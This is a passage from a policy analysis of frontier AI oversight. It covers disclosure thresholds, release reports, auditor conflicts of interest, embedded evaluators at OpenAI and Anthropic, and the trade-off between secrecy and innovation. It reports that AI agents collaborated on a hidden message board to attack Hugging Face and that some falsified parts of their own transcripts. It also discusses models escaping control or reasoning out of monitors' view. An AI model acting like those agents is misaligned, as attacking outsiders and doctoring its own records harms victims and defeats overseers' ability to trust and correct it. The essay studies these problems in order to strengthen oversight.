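California's law prevents one simple way of staying under the threshold by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Legislators could also add up the computing power used to train all the models in one product. They could make a company's duties depend on its total spending on training, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, or on what its models can do. A capability trigger would cover a small but dangerous model, but a developer could avoid the duty by not testing, which is the problem described in the last section. A fixed computing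 threshold is harder to dispute, so it makes sense to keep one and add a capability trigger.

Phasing in the duties as training compute rises would also help. If a company owed a short filing at 5 × 10^25 operations, a fuller report at 10^26 and an audit well above that, it would gain less by stopping just short of any one threshold.

### Duties that begin at release

A release report is due by the day the model goes on sale, when the developer is under the most pressure to hurry. In the earlier example, each week of delay puts about $77 million of Calder's revenue at risk. If the safety team needs three weeks to write a careful report, managers have a strong reason to ask for a hasty one in three days. The staff who write the report would probably otherwise be checking the model.

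Developers can also adapt their releases to the rule. California requires a report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Calder could release its improvements in small steps and argue that none of them was substantial, even though together they amounted to a new model.

More importantly, a developer can postpone the report by keeping the model inside the company. The cost of a report is too small to stop Calder from releasing a profitable model. But if a strict review before release put $1 billion at risk, as in the earlier example of a 13-week wait, Calder might use its strongest model internally for longer and sell a weaker one. The strong model would pose less risk to customers, but thieves could still steal it, and it could still escape the company's control.

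The attack on Hugging Face shows that internal models can harm outsiders. OpenAI says an internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. No release report would ever have covered that model. But the attack happened during a test of hacking ability, so it doesn't show that a release rule led OpenAI to keep the model internal.

California's confidential summaries of internal risks cover part of this gap, but a developer has to submit them only for assessments it has made. A better rule would require developers to report at fixed intervals, such as every three months, on all their most capable models, including those they use only internally. Calder could then release a model without waiting for a report, and would gain nothing by rushing the report or keeping the model internal. If publishing a report would reveal Calder's plans, Calder could send it to the regulator at once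 and publish it a few months later.

Under a fixed schedule, a dangerous model could be in use for almost three months before anyone outside the company hears of it. That delay is tolerable if models improve slowly and developers build safeguards strong enough for the models they expect to train over the next few months. If progress speeds up, developers would have to report more often. They would still have to report serious incidents immediately.

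### What staff stop writing down

Suppose that on day 41 a Calder engineer wants to message colleagues that the hacking result frightens her and that the safeguards aren't ready. If she expects a regulator or an injured customer's lawyer to read the message, she may phone a colleague instead, or write something bland. Calder's lawyers might advise her to do so.

Governments have used this argument to defend their own secrecy. Prat quotes the US Supreme Court's 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, which said that people who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". Britain's code on open government protected internal advice for a similar reason. These judgments are plausible, but they come from institutions with an interest in secrecy and don't measure how much less people write when they expect disclosure. It is unclear how strong the effect would be among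 AI developers, whose staff need written messages to coordinate.

Even a moderate loss of candour could undo a log's deterrent effect. In the earlier example, a reliable log raised the detection probability to 40 per cent, above the 26 per cent needed to deter Calder. If cautious writing in the log halved the chance of proof, the detection probability would fall to 20 per cent and Calder would skip the safeguards.

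The company would also lose information it needs. If staff become reluctant to write down their worries, there will probably be worse gaps like the one at OpenAI between the responders who had found the agents' message board and the leaders in charge of incidents.

A law can require software to automatically record test transcripts, settings, alerts and the times of decisions, so that it relies less on what people choose to write. It could punish missing or altered notes and messages more severely than an honest record of a mistake. It could also keep staff opinions out of published reports, and bar regulators from using those opinions to impose fines except after a serious incident or a cover-up.

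That protection can withhold messages an investigator needs to judge whether Calder's managers understood the danger, and a company could hide damaging facts by labeling them as opinions. The protection should therefore cover only views and early warnings. Test results and the final decision should remain open to inspection.

### Safety rules for one company in a supply chain

Effort can also move from one company to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medicine. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The paper does not model disclosure.

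In a simple case, a general developer and a specialist each pay the square of the amount of safety they add, and they share revenue equal to the product's final safety. With an even split and no regulation, each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The general developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference to stay in business. The specialist adds only the 0.49 required, so final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

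| Safety floor | Safety added by general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss at 0.49 is small, but with these payoffs a floor just above 0.375 would cut final safety by about a quarter. A floor above 0.5 would raise safety even if it applied only to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable floors for both companies can also raise the profits of both, because each can then rely on the other to do its share.

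*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not reproduce the backfiring effect. In its model, one provider supplies several competing firms, and the firms lose money when their products cause accidents. A floor for either the provider or the firms never lowers total investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive companies out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly.

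The results seem to depend mainly on how the companies that adapt an AI model respond when its developer does less on safety. In Tsoy's model, these companies make up the shortfall until they reach their own preferred level of safety, with or without regulation, so a weak regulatory floor gives the developer no new reason to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they add a fixed amount to whatever they receive unless the floor forces them to add more, and the developer takes advantage of that by doing less.

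The more realistic response may depend on the hazard. A company that adapts a model can train it not to give bad legal advice, but it probably can't correct a tendency to deceive that arose in the original training. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it offers little reassurance about the hazards that frontier AI laws address.

Neither model covers what would happen if only one company had to disclose its safety work. A general developer might still do less safety work if customers saw only the specialist's report and held the specialist responsible for any fault. If each company separately reported its own safety work, it would be harder for the general developer to leave that work to the specialist unnoticed.

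## Who chooses, pays and limits the auditor

Separate reports from a developer and from the companies that adapt its models help only if someone checks them. Under most current arrangements, a private auditor checks them, and the developer chooses that auditor, decides what it may see and often pays it.

### Why an auditor might go easy on its client

Suppose Calder's auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from the contract, expects to keep it for five more years, and discovers that Calder skipped a safeguard. If reporting this raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If it leaves the finding out and someone later exposes the omission, it loses its other clients. It has reason to be honest if

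q × R > $2.5 million,

where q is the chance of exposure and R is the value of the other contracts. An accounting firm with 99 other clients of the same size has $495 million at stake, so an exposure risk of just over 0.5 per cent keeps it honest. An AI auditor with four other clients has only $20 million at stake, and the risk must exceed 12.5 per cent.

The conflict of interest matters even if every auditor is sincere, because auditors differ over how much testing is enough, and Calder will probably hire one that is satisfied with less.

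A developer can withhold access as well as money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from developers for its assessments. But it can't examine a company's unreleased models or internal records without the company's permission, so it still risks losing access.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, who measured the pollutants in their smoke and waste water and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system.

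The experiment covered 473 plants. Of these, 233 were picked at random to move to the new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent teams then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

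Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey found that their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. If pollution follows a bell curve, a typical plant under the new system was cleaner than about 58 per cent of those under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

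The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. False reports were also routine in that market before the trial, so the same reform would probably change less where most auditors are already honest.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If a thorough audit of Calder cost $20 million a year, a levy to pay for it would take 0.05 per cent of Calder's revenue.

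Random assignment is harder because so few organisations are qualified. Suppose six could audit Calder, but two already do other work for it and a third has just hired several of Calder's staff. A regulator would draw from the remaining three, and each could expect to audit Calder again about every third year. Calder couldn't dismiss a harsh auditor, but it could answer questions slowly the next time or offer the auditor's best people jobs. The problem is worse because auditors have only about five possible clients, so an auditor that falls out with one developer loses the goodwill of a fifth of its market.

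The largest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI audits is probably that AI evaluators have no simple meter to read. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, and a large gap between the readings suggested a false report. Two competent AI evaluators can study the same transcripts carefully and honestly and still disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer.

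Parts of an AI audit can still be repeated. A second team could rerun the day-41 hacking test on the stored checkpoint, or insert known faults into a sample of transcripts and count how many the auditor finds. But an auditor whose pay depended only on those checks would have reason to neglect the judgments that nobody can repeat, much as Calder's safety team neglected deception when customers rewarded hacking scores.

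The plants in the Gujarat trial were also legally required to be audited. Most AI evaluators in 2026 worked at the developer's invitation, and the trial did not test auditors who depended on the audited firm's continued consent.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Until 2026, developers usually had final approval over what evaluators published. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's research on whether criminals could retrain one of OpenAI's openly released models to be dangerous. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the post it published about the review. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information it could include.

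The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strained this sort of arrangement much more. OpenAI invited METR to investigate its agents' behavior, and METR brought in a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, how the behaviour arose in training and whether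 it was part of a wider pattern.

The auditors could not run the model most responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could request data but not fetch it themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Three people could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they used AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading. Some copies of Sol had used the agents' message board. METR warns that it would have struggled to notice if Sol's analysis had been misleading.

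OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The public report opens with a statement that, apart from the omitted excerpts and the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

METR admits in a footnote that its staff knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiation over redactions. Auditors seldom admit such a conflict of interest. METR stands by its substantive claims, but the footnote doesn't identify the affected passages, so readers can't tell whether the changes were trivial.

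METR was motivated by the public good rather than greed. A milder report that persuades five developers to admit investigators could do more good than a harsher one that persuades none. But this reasoning benefits any developer that can refuse access, even if the evaluator has good motives.

The evidence also shows limits to OpenAI's influence. The report contained damaging findings, including that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI also widened access when the investigators pointed out gaps. It had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit it had added another 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

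OpenAI had its own reasons to be generous, because the attack was already public and an investigation that looked like a whitewash would have done the company little good. If no outsider had noticed the attack, METR would have had much less leverage and might not have known there was anything to investigate.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. According to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak.

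Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that they can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. The highest level, which METR has, adds access close to an employee's, with similar rights to publish.

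The middle and highest levels remove the veto, which was the most obvious reason for an evaluator to soften a finding. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and could decline to invite METR back.

An evaluator at the lowest level has an incentive to be lenient, because the company it reviews decides whether to promote it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level now, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio may be entirely candid despite this incentive. Anthropic could weaken the incentive by stating in advance what earns a promotion, such as secure handling of data, and letting someone else judge whether the evaluator has met the standard.

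Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (a model's internal design). Withholding the architecture could matter a great deal for safety. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people check it for signs of deception, but a model with a new design could do that reasoning without writing it out. An evaluator who can't see the design would have to infer the change from how the model behaves.

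Six people is also a small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's documents. Krell is commenting from outside, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his expectation, since three people had to rely on AI to read one week of records.

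### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn less from access to documents if staff are afraid to explain them. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account, traces the dismissals to a suspected leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI began an investigation within weeks. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked with METR, and asked to see the staff's chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats were set to delete automatically. Greenblatt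 denies being the source, and the three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI says its investigation found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for the firings. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific.

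The researchers believe they lost their jobs because they pressed for safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened the latest message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

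Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's evidence. A company is entitled to stop leaks, and self-deleting messages remove the record that might have cleared the researchers or proved the case against them. For later audits, though, what the remaining staff believe may matter more than who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but caution is natural when nobody outside the investigation knows which conversation broke the rules.

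Even modest caution among staff can make an evaluator much less likely to hear about a fault. Suppose ten people at Calder know about one, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent. If the evaluator may speak to only two of the ten, the overall chance is 19 per cent even when neither is afraid.

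The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, asking the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Of these measures, private interviews would do the most to reduce staff's fear of speaking openly, provided that the developer can't find out who said what.

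### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week over the Hugging Face attack and what the state says were dozens of similar incidents. A company facing such a lawsuit benefits from credible outside assessors but also has a reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

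The arrangement with Apollo, which specialises in tests for deception, has the most published detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will see selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess.

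METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests independence. But if developers are known to buy evaluators, other evaluators may hope for an offer, which a fierce critic is less likely to get.

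Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow, only two of the four assessors seem really free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the pledge an overpromise that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

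OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody forced OpenAI to do this and that the partners are credible, but agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord, whose commitments are weaker, and did not mention Altman's promise.

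Under the published terms, the critics are right that Apollo's team has less access than an employee. An employee can read Slack and walk over to a colleague's desk, and Apollo's team can't freely do either. Whether OpenAI is retreating or starting small will depend on what it offers after the four months.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that logs rarely contain, such as whether managers understood a warning. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers can question the refusal.

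Evaluators' rights to reveal redactions varied widely over the year. The table includes METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms of that review.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the developer could withhold | Could the evaluator reveal redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July to August | All but a broad summary of a 61-page report, plus sensitive details in the summary | Not independently |
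| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Yes, in agreed wording or a general statement |
| Anthropic, middle and highest levels, from October | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and it may challenge them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and it may explain how they affect its conclusions |

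A developer can remove a passage without consequence if nobody knows it is missing. If the evaluator can say that something was removed, readers may suspect the worst, though the developer may only be protecting a training method. Readers learn much more if the evaluator has seen the passage and is allowed to say how much it mattered.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

**Licensed verifiers.** Under some proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, the state sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a developer in court. Supporters argue that competing private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency and can update their standards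 faster.

The essay's main objection is that developers would still typically select and pay the verifier. A licence helps if the state checks the verifier's work and can shut it down. In the earlier example, the auditor stayed honest only if the risk of exposure exceeded 12.5 per cent. If the state re-examined one audit in five and found half the omissions in those audits, the risk would be 10 per cent, which is too low. Re-examining one in three would raise it to about 17 per cent. But a state that has licensed only three verifiers may hesitate to shut one down, and the verifiers would know that.

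**Assignment by a public body**, the Gujarat remedy, addresses the conflict of interest most directly because the developer can't choose a lenient auditor. The main objection is the shortage of auditors. A fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would leave an auditor little to gain by pleasing the developer, but the team would leave just as it had learned how the company works. The public body would also need enough expertise to recognise a qualified auditor and the legal power to make the developer open its records, since the developer could otherwise refuse the auditor access.

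**Mandatory insurance.** AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance for developers, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. If an insurer is too lenient with Calder, it may have to pay for an accident Calder causes.

The difficulty is that losses from a disaster could exceed what a policy covers. Suppose skipping the four weeks of safeguards raises the chance of a disaster from 1 to 3 per cent, and the policy pays up to $1 billion. The insurer's expected payout rises by $20 million, so Calder's premium would rise by roughly that much, while Calder gains $308 million by skipping the safeguards. For the premium alone to deter Calder, the policy would have to cover more than $15.4 billion. An insurer could also refuse to cover Calder, which would stop the release if the law required developers to have insurance before selling a model. But insurers have almost no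 record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds, and they have no financial reason to worry about harm above the policy's limit.

**Levels of assurance.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of confidence that an audit can support. The lowest comes from a time-limited examination of particular systems, and the highest from continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

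Grades would stop a developer from presenting six days of work on seven questions as a full audit. Customers and insurers could also demand a particular grade. However, a grade describes how much evidence the auditor had and how hard the auditor was to deceive, so a lenient auditor with excellent access could still write a misleading report. The top grade also depends on methods for verifying training and computer use that don't yet work at the scale of frontier models.

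A government could pay auditors for each fault they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows how this can backfire when developers adapt to their auditor. If good auditing tools cost 4 per audit and a finding earns 20, an auditor known to have good tools loses 4, because the developer behaves well and there is nothing to find. A careless auditor breaks even, because it buys no tools and doesn't notice when the developer cuts corners. Auditors therefore stop buying good tools.

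The paper recommends "vigilant incentives" instead, under which the government pays the auditor unless it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the fee is 10 and the tools for a careful audit cost 4, a careful auditor keeps 6. A careless auditor keeps all 10 unless the government discovers what it missed, in which case it gets nothing, so it earns less on average than the careful one once the chance of discovery exceeds 40 per cent.

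That chance is the weak point, because someone else has to find what the auditor overlooked. In Gujarat, a second team with an instrument could do that within weeks. For a frontier model, the evidence might come only from an accident years later, and a court would then have to decide whether a careful auditor would have foreseen it. Paying for vigilance therefore works best when the parts of an audit that a second team can check are also covered by repeated tests on stored checkpoints.

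## What rivals learn from a developer's disclosures

An auditor who reruns tests on Calder's stored checkpoints works with the files that a rival would most like to have. Even a vague hint from those files could save a rival money. Suppose any of ten techniques could explain the jump in hacking skill on day 41, and each costs $10 million to try. A rival that tries them in random order will spend $55 million on average to find the right one. If the rival learns from Calder's release report that the technique is one of two, the average falls to $15 million. The complete settings file would reduce it only a little further, to $10 million.

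Developers therefore have a reason to redact phrases that look harmless to an outsider, but an assessor may need those phrases to judge whether the model is dangerous.

### What rivals and assessors want from a training record

| Item in Calder's records | What a rival could do with it | How far an assessor of risk needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Build a cheaper or stronger model on the same design | Little for most tests, but a lot if the design lets the model reason without writing its reasoning out |
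| Data mix | Buy or collect the same sources and combine them in the same proportions | Needs to know about hazardous content and overlap with test questions, but rarely the exact proportions |
| Computing budget | Estimate Calder's costs, its next release date and how far ahead it is | A rough total is usually enough |
| Training method | Reproduce the gain in skill | Often needs details, because the wrong rewards can teach a model to deceive |
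| Failed attempts | Avoid the same dead ends | Needs those that concern safety, such as safeguards that didn't work or tests that Calder repeated until the model passed |
| Safety findings | Look for the same fault and copy the remedy | Needs nearly all of them |

For some of these items, a summary gives the assessor most of what it needs. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that governments check whether a developer's planned computing power, length of run, dataset size and predicted capability are consistent, and ask further questions if they aren't. Rounded figures would be good enough for that check, and rivals would learn less from them about Calder's costs.

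An assessor can also learn a lot from results alone. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the public evidence included capability tests, the behaviour of released models, the safeguards in use and the models' similarity to earlier generations. An assessor who knows an older model well has less need to study the design of a new one that closely resembles it.

The training method is harder to summarise. The first of four claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert the company's intentions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI will give Apollo relevant training data and records of how staff intervened in training. Apollo could hardly judge the claim without seeing what the training rewarded, but a rival with the same records could learn how OpenAI trains its models.

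*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by recipient. Only governments would see how a developer builds its models. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would see risks, incidents and safeguards. The paper notes that these categories overlap. In its biology example, a list of the biology data used in training would go only to governments, but a decision to leave out papers on dangerous biology counts as a safeguard, so participating rivals would see it. If a developer fully described what it had left out, those rivals could work out much of what it had kept.

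### How disclosure affects investment in research

Suppose Calder can spend $100 million on a new training technique that has an even chance of working. If the technique works and stays secret, it earns Calder $300 million, so the project makes a profit of $50 million on average. If Calder has to publish the technique and copying cuts its earnings to $180 million, the project loses $10 million on average, and Calder drops it.

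Suppose that each of Calder's four rivals plans to try the same idea. If all five companies work in secret, they spend a total of $500 million to answer one question. If Calder goes first and publishes a failure, the other four save $400 million between them. If Calder publishes a success, they can copy it for much less than $100 million each.

Calder has no reason to disclose a failure voluntarily, because a rival that wastes $100 million on the same technique becomes a weaker competitor. A law could require developers to publish their failures but not their successes, which would protect most of what Calder earns from a success. But if rivals knew that Calder had tried the technique, they would infer from its silence that the technique worked.

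Safety findings are easier to share. Calder loses little if rivals copy a safeguard, unless customers choose Calder for its safety. It may gain from the copying if an accident at another company would lead to stricter rules for everyone. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, without needing each other's training methods, and published the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's models to be at least as well aligned as its own, and found some worrying behaviour in two others.

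The same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its Claude models for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. According to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at writing, coding and safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but safety research can be hard to separate from competition because a rival can also use a benchmark to find where it needs to improve.

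Some safety methods are also commercially valuable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may both prevent accidents and attract customers, so a developer that shares it gives up part of its advantage over rivals. Kolt and colleagues found it unclear whether information about such techniques should go to other developers or only to governments.

### Company accounts and patent applications

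Economists have measured how disclosure rules affected innovation in other industries. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) examines the European rule that limited-liability firms must publish their accounts. Each country can exempt firms below a size it chooses, so the rule covers more of an industry in some countries than in others. The study applied each country's limits to a standard European distribution of firm sizes for each industry, so that local differences in how firms had grown could not distort the comparison. It covered up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018 and measured innovation mainly through confidential surveys of firms.

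Requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5 per cent fall in the share of firms that innovated (a drop from 40 to 38 per cent, for example). The average firm also spent less on innovation, but total spending in the industry did not fall, because a few firms, probably larger ones, spent more. The firms that had to report innovated less, while the effect on other firms, such as their competitors, suppliers and customers, was positive.

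Germany barely enforced the disclosure rule until 2007, which allowed a second test on more than 20,000 firms. When enforcement began, innovation fell more in local markets where the rule covered a larger share of firms. Total spending on innovation also fell in those markets, mainly in small niche markets with only one or two firms, where few others could benefit from the published accounts.

Breuer and colleagues also found lower profit margins where more firms had to report, which suggests that competitors and customers could see from the accounts where firms made their money. Reporting made it easier for firms to raise finance, but not by enough to make up for the lower margins. The shift towards large firms is harder to interpret, because the largest firms had to report everywhere and differences between countries' rules mostly affected smaller ones.

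The evidence on patents is more favourable to disclosure. American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, fearing it would harm inventors and lead to fewer inventions.

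Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions, since the 18-month rule had applied in Europe all along. Because each pair covered one invention, differences in quality between inventions could not explain the results.

After the change, later patents cited the American patents 14.7 per cent more often over ten years, and the first citations came sooner. Very similar patents became less alike and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer inventors were duplicating one another's work. Firms whose patents the law made public about 16 months sooner than other firms' also increased their research spending by 4 per cent. This result is less certain than the citation result because it compares different firms rather than two versions of the same invention.

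### What the two studies imply for AI

Legal protection probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Once inventors receive a patent, they can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention after the application became public. American inventors could also keep an application secret until the patent was granted if they gave up foreign protection. A firm that publishes its accounts has no such protection if a rival then enters its most profitable market.

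Calder's data mix and training settings are more like the accounts in this respect. Calder might be able to patent a training technique, but it would struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside a private data centre. A law that forced developers to publish their methods would therefore probably discourage some research. The European study can't show how much, because it measured the effect of revealing profits rather than technical methods.

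Current American laws will probably have a much smaller effect, because they mostly require test results and let developers redact trade secrets. They also place the heaviest duties on the largest developers, so if rivals learn from these disclosures, the benefit may go mainly to smaller companies, the reverse of the European pattern.

AI methods also spread without any disclosure law. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals study one another's products. If Calder's rivals would learn a technique within a few months anyway, Calder loses only those months of advantage by publishing it now. The rivals also gain less from the publication than they would if the technique could stay secret for years.

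Spreading knowledge can be dangerous in AI, though neither study treats it that way. If four more companies got the technique that taught Calder's model to break into networks, thieves would have four more such models to steal. Publishing the method could also help criminals directly. Security is therefore a reason to keep some methods secret, even when society would gain from less duplicated research.

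### The negotiations of October 2026

Leaks became a practical concern when developers agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) gave the first details of both companies' negotiations over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October and feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators, and its final terms with METR a week later included no veto.

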